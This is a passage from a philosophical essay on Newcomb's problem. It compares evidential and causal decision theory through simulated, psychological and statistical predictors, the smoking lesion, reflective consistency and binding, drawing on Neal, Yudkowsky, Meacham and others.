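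In the human case, Neal argues that the original and the copy make separate decisions. He imagines a predictor whose simulations are a little unreliable. To allow for this, it runs three, with different random events in each, and goes by what the majority does. Suppose that you and all three copies choose at random, each taking one box with the same probability p. The probability that at least two of the three copies take one box is

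q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the original's expected payoff in dollars is

1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p).

If p = 1, the expected payoff is exactly $1,000,000. The maximum is $1,000,000.08, reached where 6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000, which gives p ≈ 0.99983. The original and each copy then take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The original gains an average of 17 cents from the open box and loses only about 8 cents from the closed box, because a single copy that takes both boxes is outvoted, and two copies rarely do so together.

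A chooser inside the problem can reach the same answer. There are three copies and one original, so s = 3/4. If you are a copy, your choice matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000.

This is zero at p ≈ 0.99983. Two-boxing would become the better act if you considered one-boxing with a higher probability than that, and one-boxing would if you considered a slightly lower one. EDT and CDT agree here because your beliefs about the other choosers depend on the probability you use, not on the outcome of your randomising.

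The gain is only eight cents, but any gain is enough for Neal's argument. If the original and the copies were one person who necessarily made one choice, they could only all take one box, for $1,000,000, or all take both, for $1,000. The extra eight cents comes from occasions when the original takes both boxes while most of the copies take one, so their acts must be able to differ. But Neal assumes that they all use the same probability p. Someone who thinks there is only one decision could still say, consistently with the example, that it is the choice of p, a single policy that the four choosers carry out separately.

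The formula also has an awkward consequence for the simulation account. If you are certain that the other choosers will all take both boxes, then p = 0 and the advantage of one-boxing is −$250, because one copy's vote can't change the majority. Under CDT you should then take both boxes too, and if everyone reasons like this, the original leaves with $1,000. With a single copy, the causal advantage didn't depend on what you expected the other chooser to do. With three, the argument needs a further condition, though a weak one: p must be above about 1 in 6,000.

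### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

A two-boxer may accept all of this and object that it addresses a different problem. Nozick asked what to do when the predictor has already acted. Someone who may be the copy isn't sure that it has, so she isn't sure that she faces Nozick's problem. One of Neal's own conditions is that choosers believe they know everything about the set-up except the prediction, and he admits that a simulation could be seen as breaking it. Another is that a chooser has no wish to affect what other participants receive. If the copy counts as a participant in its own right, its concern for the original appears to break that condition too.

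Neal is willing to accept either answer. If these conditions exclude simulations, he maintains that no genuine Newcomb's problem can have a nearly perfect predictor. If they allow simulations, a causal decision theorist should take one box. His argument that the appeal of one-boxing doesn't favour EDT over CDT works either way.

The two-boxer could restore the original question by stipulating that you know you are the flesh-and-blood chooser. Then s = 0, and under CDT you should take both boxes. But it is hard to see how you could know this. If the predictor tells the original that she is real, it has to tell the copy the same thing. Otherwise the copy would be thinking about a different situation, and its choice would no longer be a good guide to the original's. The same goes for any other clue in the room. So anyone who adds the stipulation has to explain how the original knows she is real,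 or describe a predictor that doesn't need a copy.

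## Should you one-box if the predictor does not simulate you?

Suppose the predictor is a psychologist who interviews you, forms an opinion of your character, fills the boxes and leaves. She hasn't run a copy of you, so you know you are the original. Two commenters on LessWrong discussed whether you should still take one box. One thought many people gave the right answer for the wrong reason, and wrote that a simulation argument "shouldn't be a prerequisite to one-boxing" because taking one box would still be rational against a psychologist who is right 75% of the time.

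At that accuracy, the evidential expected values are:

- one-boxing: 0.75 × 1,000,000 = 750,000
- two-boxing: 1,000 + 0.25 × 1,000,000 = 251,000

The second commenter pointed out that these averages hide a pattern. Suppose the psychologist interviews 100 people who will take one box and 100 who will take both, and correctly predicts the choices of 75 people in each group.

| | She expected one-boxing | She expected two-boxing | Average winnings |
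|---|---|---|---|
| **100 one-boxers** | 75 win $1,000,000 each | 25 win nothing | $750,000 |
| **100 two-boxers** | 25 win $1,001,000 each | 75 win $1,000 each | $251,000 |

One-boxers are far richer on average, but within each column the two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The second commenter concluded that you should, if possible, make the predictor expect one-boxing and then take both boxes. You can't do this against a good enough judge of character, who will expect you to one-box only if you really are a one-boxer.

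### The psychologist and the sociologist

Earlier in the exchange, the second commenter replaced the psychologist with a sociologist who predicts your choice from demographic facts alone, with better-than-chance accuracy. The second commenter said that you should take both boxes in this case, and the first agreed, provided you know that the sociologist relies mostly on factors beyond your control.

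The sociologist might be just as accurate as the psychologist, so accuracy can't explain the change of advice. An interview can reveal how you reason, and your reasoning also produces your choice. Your age and postcode, however, stay the same no matter how you reason. The first commenter granted that your final decision never affects what is in the boxes, but said the causes of the decision do. Both commenters were therefore asking whether the forecast depends on anything your reasoning controls.

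Whether the predictor simulates you makes no difference under either standard theory. Under CDT, you should take both boxes in either case, because the prediction is finished before you choose. Under EDT, you should take one box in either case, as long as the predictor's accuracy applies to you.

The sociologist's success rate may not apply to you. If she sorts people by age and income, you may be able to guess her forecast before you choose, like the philosophy student who could work out that her closed box was empty. The psychologist's success rate can fail to apply too. The second commenter observed that an actor or a poker player would expect to be harder to read than most people, and the first commenter turned out to be a poker player. So you might take both boxes against the sociologist because you can't control her forecast, or because her success rate is weak evidence about your own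 case. To separate these reasons, we need a predictor who uses only statistics but whose accuracy does apply to you.

### A predictor that uses only statistics

Neal describes a predictor that doesn't simulate you, and thinks someone with "ample funds and flexible ethical principles" could build it today. It sorts people by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, or have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These facts don't have to cause anyone's choice. Height could help predict choices merely because shorter people are more often women, if women and men tend to choose differently.

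In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a first category, in which 5% would take one box, and 20% belong to a second, in which 55% would. Out of every 100 people, 15 are one-boxers, with four in the first category and eleven in the second. If the predictor predicts two-boxing for everyone in the first category and one-boxing for everyone in the second, it correctly predicts 11 of the 15 one-boxers (73.3%) and 76 of the 85 two-boxers (89.4%). It can make the two rates equal by also predicting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the first category. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group, far above the evidential threshold of 50.05%.

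The predictor has to know how many people in each category would take one box. People may act differently when the money is real than they say they would, so Neal's predictor runs a trial in which it lies to the participants. It convinces them that it already has a certain accuracy, watches what they choose, and checks whether those choices would let it reach that accuracy. If they wouldn't, it claims a different accuracy to a new group. Once it finds an accuracy it can reach, it can truthfully tell later participants how accurate it is.

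The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried something similar in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers in the session and predicted what they would do in a Newcomb problem with stakes of only about a dollar, and 65% took one box. There was no such program, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures overstate how accurate a real program could be, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people. Still, the rule's accuracy could be much lower than these figures and remain above 50.05%.

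Neal also requires that the accuracy apply to the chooser. Let C be the event that the forecast is correct, A₁ and A₂ the acts of taking one box and taking both, and B everything you know, including your private thoughts. His condition (k) is that your credences satisfy

P(C | A₁ and B) = P(C | A₂ and B) = R.

The condition is that once you suppose you have made a particular choice, nothing else you know should change your credence that the prediction was right. It fails if you know which category you are in and how often the predictor expects one-boxing from that category. Your credence that the closed box is full then doesn't depend on your choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The condition holds if you have no idea which category you are in, which is plausible when the categories depend on brain measurements or genes. It also holds if you know your category but know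 nothing that distinguishes it from the others.

Private knowledge is the main threat to the condition. You might come up with a clever new argument for taking both boxes and doubt that the predictor could have anticipated it from statistics. Neal admits that it is hard to guarantee nobody will have such thoughts. The predictor can make these thoughts less likely by keeping its categories secret, or by making the categories so narrow that your peculiarities may be common in yours.

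EDT and CDT can disagree even when the condition holds only roughly. In the most lopsided of Neal's examples with two categories, a participant has a credence of about 0.77 that the forecast is right if she takes one box, but only 0.29 if she takes both. The average is 0.53, which exceeds the threshold, so EDT recommends taking one box. The two theories can therefore conflict even when the predictor knows nothing about how you think.

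### From the smoking lesion to the boxes

Neal argues that you should take both boxes against this predictor, and he builds up to this with easier cases. The first is the *smoking lesion*. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that smokers are much more likely to get lung cancer, but only because a certain lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Smoking does not raise her risk, whether or not she has the lesion. Should she smoke?

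Most people on both sides of Newcomb's problem think Susan should smoke. Neal says that, as far as he knows, everyone does, but there are exceptions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* would take one box and would not smoke. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* disputes the usual verdict on a similar case, in which a gene causes throat abscesses and chewing gum is evidence that you have the gene.

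This seems to be a problem for EDT, because smoking would be evidence that Susan has the lesion. Its defenders usually answer with the *tickle defence*. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, so Susan can tell from her craving, or "tickle", that she probably has it. Smoking gives her no further evidence, and since she enjoys it, she should smoke under EDT as well. Neal suspects this is too clever, and that people conclude she should smoke by thinking about causes.

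The tickle defence makes the smoking lesion a poor guide to Newcomb's problem, in which everyone wants money and there is no telltale craving. Neal therefore changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and knows the medical facts, and the lesion influences which decision rule people follow. People with the lesion tend to reason as causal decision theorists and smoke, while people without it tend to abstain. Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has called this kind of influence absurd. He argues that a lesion that causes smoking would also do so in people who have never heard of the correlation, and their choice would not depend on which decision theory they followed. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone has heard of it.

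In the changed story, deciding to smoke is new evidence that Susan has the lesion, so under EDT she should apparently abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, and asks how an evidentialist who would smoke in the first story can justify abstaining in the second. Someone who decided the first case by thinking about causes will probably find it equally obvious that she should smoke in the second. But an evidentialist can consistently treat the two differently by using the tickle defence, because Susan's craving has already given her evidence of the lesion in the first story but not in the second.

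### The same forecast for everyone

Neal's next case is an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor estimates q, the proportion of people in your population who would take one box, rather than predicting your choice in particular. It puts the million in everyone's closed box if q is above one half and leaves all the closed boxes empty if q is below one half. You are told that q is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

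Suppose R is 0.8, so that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box. You start out thinking these equally likely, and you regard yourself as typical. If you then take one box, your credence that one-boxers are the majority should be

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, if you take both boxes you should have a credence of 0.8 that two-boxers are the majority and that your closed box is empty. The evidential values are 800,000 for one box and 201,000 for two, the same as for a personal forecast of equal accuracy. Under CDT you should take both boxes.

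Neal hopes that this case makes the causal answer easier to see. Everyone in the population finds the same thing in the closed box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. One-boxers often taunt two-boxers with "Why ain'cha rich?", but the taunt makes no sense here. One-boxers *expect* to be rich only because each takes her own choice as a sign of what most people do.

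An evidentialist can reply by comparing more than one population. Suppose there are two towns of 100 people, with 80 one-boxers in the first and 20 in the second, and everyone else two-boxes. The predictor fills every closed box in the first town and none in the second. Across both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, although each two-boxer gets $1,000 more than the one-boxers in her own town. This is the same reversal as in the psychologist's table, with towns in place of forecasts. The impersonal problem draws attention to the comparison within a town, but you don't know which town you live in, and under EDT your choice is evidence about that.

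### The Norwegians and the Italians

Neal then returns to personal forecasts and imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. Most of the Norwegians are Protestant, have read *Peer Gynt* and rarely eat spaghetti. Most of the Italians are Catholic, have read *The Divine Comedy* and eat spaghetti often. The two groups also differ in their genes, in the examples of careful reasoning they grew up with, and perhaps in their first thoughts about Newcomb's problem.

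The predictor is right 80% of the time, and you don't know how. It may have church membership lists, library lending records, bowling scores or restaurant orders. As you reach for both boxes, you expect the closed one to be empty, and you can think of many explanations. Perhaps reading *The Divine Comedy* makes people take two boxes, or makes them take one. Or perhaps books about predestination that you discussed with other members of your church influenced your thinking and theirs.

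Neal argues that if you knew the true explanation in full, you would clearly see that you should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke. Since this holds for every possible explanation, you should also take both boxes when you don't know which one is true. He thinks this is harder to see in Newcomb's problem than in the smoking lesion only because there are too many possible explanations for anyone to picture them all.

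Neal also suggests a psychological reason why people take one box. Shafir and Tversky found that some people in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, but would refuse if they knew it, whether or not the other player had cooperated. They called this "quasi-magical thinking". It may explain some one-boxing by people who have never studied the problem. But it doesn't show that one-boxing is a mistake, and it seems a poor explanation of why philosophers who have worked through the calculations and defend EDT in print would take one box.

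### Would you pay for a genetic test?

The philosopher John Pollock argued in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) that thinking about how the predictor works supports a form of causal decision theory (CDT). In his example, as Neal recounts it, you learn that people with one variant of a gene tend to take one box, that people with the other variant tend to take both, and that the predictor fills the boxes according to your variant. You can then take a genetic test to find out what is in the closed box.

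If the test shows the one-box variant, the million is in the closed box, and if it shows the two-box variant, that box is empty. You should take both boxes in either case. Pollock considers this uncontroversial, and nearly all defenders of EDT and CDT would agree. He concludes that you should take both boxes without any test, and that it would be foolish to pay $500 for the test.

Pollock first supposes that the gene influences only people who haven't fully worked out the problem. If the two variants are equally common, someone who has worked it out and takes both boxes wins $501,000 on average. Neal, himself a two-boxer, objects that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because such a person wouldn't expect the closed box to be empty. In a proper version, the gene must also be a good guide to the choices of people who have reasoned carefully.

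In *Evidence, decision and causality*, Ahmed (2014) defends EDT and rejects the inference from two-boxing after the test to two-boxing without it. He replies, in a passage Neal quotes, that you face different problems before and after the test. Your choice is a symptom of what the closed box contains only before the test, because afterwards you know your variant and can learn nothing more from your choice. You can therefore rationally take one box before the test and both after it. Pollock could object that the test doesn't change what your choice *causes*, but Ahmed thinks that anyone who treats this as decisive is already assuming that EDT is false.

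Ahmed's reply succeeds as a defence of EDT. Pollock relies on the principle that if you would prefer an act whatever you learned, you should prefer it now. An evidentialist accepts this only when the act is not evidence about what you would learn, and in Newcomb's problem it is. Someone who already finds EDT convincing has no reason to give it up because of the gene.

But EDT also gives advice about whether to take the test, and that advice is harder to accept. Let m be your credence, before you decide anything, that the million is there, and suppose that agreeing to a test is no evidence about your gene. If you take a free test and then both boxes, you can expect

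m × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

If you refuse the test and take one box, the evidential value is R × 1,000,000. If R = 0.9 and m = 0.5, the value is 501,000 with the test and 900,000 without it. Under EDT you should therefore refuse free information about the box, and even pay a large sum to avoid it.

Suppose you have long been sure that you would take one box. Your credence that you have the one-box variant is already 0.9, so m is 0.9 too. The free test is then worth $901,000, and under EDT you should pay $500 for it, since that still leaves you $500 ahead. You would be paying for the test even though you know beforehand that you will take both boxes whatever the result. Neal describes the same behaviour in the changed smoking story, where he thinks an evidentialist would pay for a test and then smoke regardless of the result. He finds this clearly irrational.

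An evidentialist can accept both results, since each follows from treating an act as a symptom until you have better evidence. But many people will find them harder to believe than the claim that you should one-box. The gene test doesn't refute EDT, but it makes the theory less attractive as a general explanation of why you should leave the thousand dollars.

*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* discusses a similar gene and presumes that most LessWrong readers would take one box but would chew gum or smoke in the medical cases, even though the causal diagrams are the same. The post suggests that people imagine a tickle in the medical cases but not in the case of the boxes. In a comment, Wei Dai argues that how the predictor found the gene also matters. You should take both boxes if it picked a gene at random that happened to correlate with two-boxing. But if it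 searched for a gene that correlated with two-boxing, the choices of everyone who reasons as you do helped determine which gene it found, and you may do better to take one. The argument for taking one box treats your choice and theirs as results of the same reasoning, so it goes beyond both CDT and the simulation account.

### Other reasons for taking one box

None of these predictors runs a conscious copy of you, so your self-locating credence s is zero. A causal decision theorist who takes one box only because she may be the copy should therefore take both boxes against the psychologist, the sociologist and the predictor in the Norwegian and Italian town. Someone who claims only that possibly being a simulation is a *sufficient* reason to take one box can still do so against them, but the simulation account gives her no reason to.

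EDT gives you a reason to one-box that doesn't require the predictor to simulate you, and philosophers have offered others. Once you believe that you will take both boxes, you expect to leave with only $1,000. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that you could then justify your choice only by the aim of getting more than you *would* get if you took one box, and denies that this aim is intelligible. A causal decision theorist will find it intelligible. Someone choosing between two bad jobs takes the better one because the other would be worse, even though she expects to be unhappy in either.

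Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person's beliefs and intentions must fit together over time, and that a decision is part of that longer pattern. They compare it to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective even though the club has already hit the ball. Taking one box would likewise complete a pattern that began before the predictor looked at you. Neal objects that people can think again after the predictor has acted and reach a different conclusion, as the problem expressly allows. He seems right that people can do this, but Viger and colleagues could still maintain that a rational person wouldn't.

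The first LessWrong commenter gave another reason, which is that you choose to be the kind of person who predictably takes one box, and so you take one box when the time comes. This commenter thought that people on the forum were using the simulation argument as a substitute for being reflectively consistent. The reason works with the psychologist, who may notice what kind of person you have become, but not with the sociologist, because resolving to take one box won't change your age or postcode.

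## What is reflective consistency, and how does it lead to one-boxing?

An agent is reflectively consistent if, given the chance to choose its own way of making decisions, it would keep the one it has. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) calls a way of deciding reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. The agent could be an AI that can rewrite its own program, or a person wondering which philosophy of choice to adopt. Even if she can't change, she is reflectively inconsistent if she thinks about Newcomb's problem beforehand and regrets that she isn't a one-boxer.

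The agent judges alternative ways of deciding by the one she uses now. A causal decision theorist, for example, asks what adopting each alternative would cause. A one-boxer can therefore ask a two-boxer whether she would keep her way of deciding, without first persuading her to accept evidential decision theory.

### Reflective consistency and keeping to a plan

Someone is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, she still prefers to carry out the plan she earlier thought best. Yudkowsky shows how people fail at this with a pair of gambles that originated with the economist Maurice Allais. At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and you get nothing. Otherwise, the position of a switch at 12:05 determines your prize. Setting Y pays $2,400 for certain, and setting X pays $2,500 with a probability of 33/34.

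Before noon, X gives you a 33% chance of $2,500 and Y gives you a 34% chance of $2,400, and many people prefer X. Once the die has shown 34 or less, Y gives you $2,400 for certain, and many of the same people prefer Y. Someone with these preferences might pay a penny before noon to move the switch from Y to X, and another penny after noon to move it back.

A causal decision theorist facing the boxes doesn't change her mind in this way. She always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. If she wants to commit to one box beforehand, it is because she wants to influence the predictor, not because she expects her preferences to change. Yudkowsky sets out this defence and answers that people who commit early to one box do no better than people who choose it on the spot, so the time of the decision shouldn't matter. A causal decision theorist will reply that only the early decision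 *causes* the box to be full. Yudkowsky admits that he hasn't yet justified looking only at outcomes, and turns to the broader idea of reflective consistency. Anyone who is dynamically inconsistent wishes that her later self would decide differently, so she is also reflectively inconsistent, but someone can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent.

You can also follow the best advance policy in one problem without being reflectively consistent in general. Under EDT you take one box, which is the best advance policy in Newcomb's problem. But an evidentialist would want to commit herself to acting against her own theory in a problem that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give you one of two sodas at random and then offer you chocolate or vanilla ice cream. One soda makes people want chocolate and the other makes them want vanilla, but they can't feel the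 change. Everyone who drank the soda that makes people want chocolate later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

When an evidentialist chooses between the ice creams, she values chocolate at 900,000 and vanilla at 101,000. Before she drinks the soda, however, committing to a flavour is no evidence about which soda she will get. Committing to chocolate is then worth 500,000 and committing to vanilla 501,000, so she would like to bind herself to vanilla, even though she would otherwise choose chocolate later.

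Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three chose one box and vanilla, and the fourth chose both boxes and vanilla. Four friends are very weak evidence about people in general, but the three one-boxers show that someone can favour one-boxing without reasoning as an evidentialist. They gave the answers they would have wanted to commit themselves to.

### A causal decision theorist who can rewrite herself

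Suppose that on Monday a causal decision theorist learns that a predictor will examine her and fill the boxes on Tuesday, then let her choose on Wednesday. She can leave her way of deciding as it is, or she can change it so that she takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. She uses CDT to compare the two options as follows.

1. The rule she has after Monday is part of what the predictor examines on Tuesday, so her choice of rule is a cause of the forecast.
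2. If she adds the exception, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability R, and on Wednesday she takes one box. The causal expected value is R × 1,000,000.
3. If she leaves her rule alone, she will take both boxes, and the predictor will wrongly expect one-boxing with probability 1 − R. The causal expected value is 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

An evidentialist does the same calculation on Wednesday, but on Monday it is a causal calculation. Adding the exception is better whenever R is above 0.5005. With R = 0.9, it is better by $799,000, so she should be willing to pay up to that amount for the change. Under CDT, then, she should stop using CDT, at least for this problem.

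Even if she thinks she has only a one in 10,000 chance of ever meeting the predictor, the exception is worth about $80 to her, and she loses nothing if they never meet.

Secretly planning to take both boxes on Wednesday wouldn't help her, because an accurate predictor would usually see through the plan.

*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, applies this reasoning to AI. If an AI built to take both boxes considers in advance that it might face Newcomb's problem, it will rewrite itself to take only one. An AI with free access to its own program can commit itself easily, whereas a person may find it hard to make a resolution she can't go back on.

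The argument doesn't require the predictor to contain a copy of the chooser or anything conscious. The rule must influence the forecast, though, so the argument works with the psychologist but not with the sociologist.

A two-boxer can escape the argument if she cares enough about how she thinks. Yudkowsky imagines a causal decision theorist so proud of her clear reasoning that no sum of money could make her act as if her choice controlled what is in the box. She would refuse to rewrite herself and would have no regrets. He calls her consistency trivial, because it comes entirely from the enormous value she places on one way of thinking. Reflective consistency therefore isn't enough to make an agent rational. Yudkowsky jokes that even an agent who always picks the first option in alphabetical order is reflectively consistent, since it would keep its own decision theory because none comes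 before "alphabetical".

An agent can also be reflectively inconsistent without being irrational. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a predictor puts a million dollars in box A only if it expects you to choose between the boxes by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences. Anyone who normally thinks about consequences would want to change how she decides in this case, but that doesn't show anything wrong with thinking about consequences.

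Yudkowsky argues that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor rewards you for *what* you will choose, however you come to choose it. He calls such problems decision-determined. Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify because it has a rule about people who choose at random, which Yudkowsky drops. Two-boxers can still object, as *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* does, that a reward for having a disposition doesn't necessarily make the later act reasonable.

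### Dispositions, resolve and binding

In 1986, the moral philosopher David Gauthier proposed a similar idea, that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to turn out at least as well as they would if she had any other disposition. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes this definition and describes a family of theories that connect rationality more closely to success. A disposition to one-box does better by Gauthier's standard than a disposition to two-box if your disposition influences the forecast and the predictor is accurate enough.

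Edward McClennen, a philosopher with a similar view, compared two ways of dealing with your own future choices. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will later want and takes precautions, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and carries it out. The sophisticated chooser often has to give something up to take her precautions, so she tends to end up worse off than the resolute chooser.

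Yudkowsky recounts one of McClennen's examples, a game in which the first player in effect decides whether to trust the second, who then decides whether to honour or exploit that trust. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player honours | Second player exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **First player trusts** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First player plays safe** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

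Whatever the first player does, the second gains a point by exploiting. The first player foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2, although both would prefer the outcome in which the first gets 4 and the second gets 3. The second player might give up 0.2 for a device that makes exploiting impossible and end up with 2.8, but a resolute second player would get the full 3 without one.

The first player has the same role here as Newcomb's predictor. The second player benefits from being resolute only if the first can tell that she is. If he can't tell, he plays safe, and she gets 1, her worst result. McClennen doesn't say that the first player can read minds, so the second player may need to make a visible commitment that involves some sacrifice. In Newcomb's problem, the player doesn't need to do this because the predictor is accurate.

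Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of binding yourself. It can mean having an extra option, such as pressing a button, that takes you straight to the result of some plan, or it can mean having the willpower to carry out whatever you plan. Only the extra option helps someone who remains a causal decision theorist throughout, because if she uses willpower to do what CDT forbids, she is no longer choosing as a causal decision theorist.

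In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz, a two-boxer, accepts at least for the sake of argument that an ideally rational agent would bind herself to one-boxing if she knew about the problem before the prediction. He describes the bound agent as an automaton who takes one box without deciding to, because by then she has no decision left to make.

Most people can't turn themselves into automata. Meacham rejects the response that if CDT gives bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, the inability is to blame and not the theory. Meacham argues that a problem in which you can bind yourself is different from one in which you can't, and that people who can't still need advice about the problem they are in.

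He shows that a theory can give such advice by constructing what he calls cohesive decision theory, on which you should do whatever you would have bound yourself to do if you had been able to. Let a strategy S be a complete plan that assigns an act to every decision you might face. Its value is

∑ P₀(w : S) × U₀(w),

where the sum is over all the ways w that the world might be. P₀(w : S) is the probability of w if you follow S, according to your *initial* credences, and U₀(w) is how much you initially value w. You find the strategy with the highest total and perform the act it assigns to your present situation. You don't need willpower, and you don't need to have made any plan. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how you work out P₀(w : S).

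### Forecasts made before the rewriting

The case is different if the predictor examined our causal decision theorist on Sunday, and she learns of this on Monday, when she is about to rewrite herself. Adding the exception for Newcomb's problem can't influence a forecast already made. Setting aside any suspicion that she is a copy, the exception would only cost her the $1,000 in the open box, so under CDT she should leave her rule alone. More generally, if she can write any exception she likes, the best one according to CDT is to take only the closed box if the predictor examined her after Monday's rewriting, and both boxes otherwise. A good enough predictor who examined her on Sunday will have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so she leaves with $1,000.

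Her new rule must cover later changes to the rule itself as well as the choice of boxes. If she still used CDT to decide about her own rules after Tuesday's examination, she would remove the exception, because the forecast would already have been made. An accurate predictor would expect her to do this.

With that addition, she may have no wish to change again. Under her new rule, she should keep the rule, and she should take both boxes if the forecast was made before she adopted it. She would then be reflectively consistent by her own standards but still two-box against some very accurate predictors, so reflective consistency doesn't guarantee one-boxing in every version of the problem.

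The predictor may make the forecast before the agent could have changed how she makes decisions. Meacham considers a predictor who acts before the agent is born, and concludes that a causal decision theorist would take both boxes even if she could bind herself. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about a forecast made from the agent's DNA at birth, since under CDT any time after birth is too late to influence it. The computer scientist Gary Drescher raised a more extreme case, in which the predictor works from a snapshot of the universe taken a billion years ago.

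These cases don't trouble an agent whom Yudkowsky calls Gloria. She compares what people who take one box and people who take both can expect to receive, then chooses as the more successful group does. She doesn't consider what her act will cause or when the predictor acted. Even if she first hears of the problem after the predictor has filled the boxes, she takes one box, and a predictor who knows how she reasons will have expected this. A causal decision theorist in the same position would find it too late to commit herself to one-boxing. But a causal decision theorist wouldn't turn herself into Gloria on Monday, so anyone who recommends Gloria's way of deciding needs a reason other than that CDT leads to it.

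### When is the advance standpoint, and how should we judge from it?

We can extend the argument to forecasts made at any time by evaluating rules with EDT, or by keeping CDT and imagining that the agent chooses her rule before any predictor has examined her.

If we use EDT, the date of the forecast doesn't matter, provided that the predictor's accuracy applies to the agent. Adopting a one-boxing rule on Monday is good evidence that she has a one-boxer's DNA, even though it doesn't change her DNA. But a causal decision theorist who refuses to judge acts by such evidence has no reason to judge rules by it, and an evidentialist would take one box on Wednesday without thinking about rules. So in the ordinary problem, appealing to an earlier standpoint adds nothing to EDT. It makes a difference only in other problems, such as Newcomb's Soda, where an evidentialist's choice on the day conflicts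 with her earlier wishes.

Even under EDT, an agent may never favor committing to one-boxing if she has always known what the boxes contain. Meacham imagines an agent whose initial credences already include this information. If she has always known that the closed box is empty, she never expects to gain anything from one-boxing, so she would bind herself to taking both boxes.

The other option is to keep CDT and move the standpoint further back. Cooper and colleagues mention that one could start before the agent's birth and imagine that she can choose her own genes, and with them whether she will be a one-boxer. From there, her choice of rule causes the forecast, so one-boxing is the best advance policy under CDT as well. But no human being has ever been able to make that choice. Unlike the causal decision theorist on Monday, who had a real choice that would make her richer, this agent has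 to act on a choice she never had. It is unclear why she should care what she would have chosen before she existed.

It also isn't obvious which moment to pick. In early statements of his view, Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. Parfit (2001) objected that different dispositions can be in your interests at different times. In Newcomb's problem, it is in your interests to be a one-boxer before the examination, but afterwards, judged causally, it would be in your interests to become a two-boxer. To prefer the earlier judgment, we need a reason why it should override the later one.

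Meacham recognises a similar difficulty with the initial credences in his own theory, since it seems arbitrary to give special weight to the first credences a person happened to have. He prefers the credences she *ought* to have if she had no evidence. That is less arbitrary, but it doesn't solve the causal version's timing problem. Forgetting what you know doesn't take you back in time, so following a strategy still doesn't cause a forecast that someone made before you were born.

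He answers the question of why anyone should obey her initial credences by saying that we are justified in accepting a cohesive theory to the extent that it gives the intuitively right advice. This is a reasonable way to choose between theories, but it does little to help a one-boxer persuade a two-boxer, because they disagree about which advice is right.

Greene justifies one-boxing differently, by comparing decision theory to a drug test, in which a researcher varies the treatment to see what difference it makes. Taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more if you vary the *act* and hold the prediction fixed. But if you vary the *decision theory* people use and let the predictor respond to it, people whose theory recommends one box end up much richer. On this view, a one-boxer can agree with a two-boxer that causes are what matter and disagree only about which cause to study.

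This explains well why someone who thinks causally might be a one-boxer. But the result depends on when the experimenter gives people their theories. One-boxers come out ahead if she does so before the predictor examines them, while two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead on average if she does so after the predictor has read their DNA. If the predictor reads their DNA at birth, she has to assign the theories before birth for one-boxers to come out ahead, so she still has to choose a standpoint.

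Another drawback of an early standpoint is that the agent knows less about the problems she will face. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but the predictor puts the million in the closed box only if it thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in the ordinary problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If they do, and the predictor is right, agents committed to two-boxing in the ordinary problem receive $1,001,000, while those committed to one-boxing in it receive $1,000.

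If both predictors are 90% accurate, being a one-boxer gains you $799,000 on average if you meet the ordinary predictor and loses you $800,000 if you meet the vengeful one. So if you are choosing your disposition in advance, you should become a one-boxer only if you think you are at least very slightly more likely to meet the ordinary predictor.

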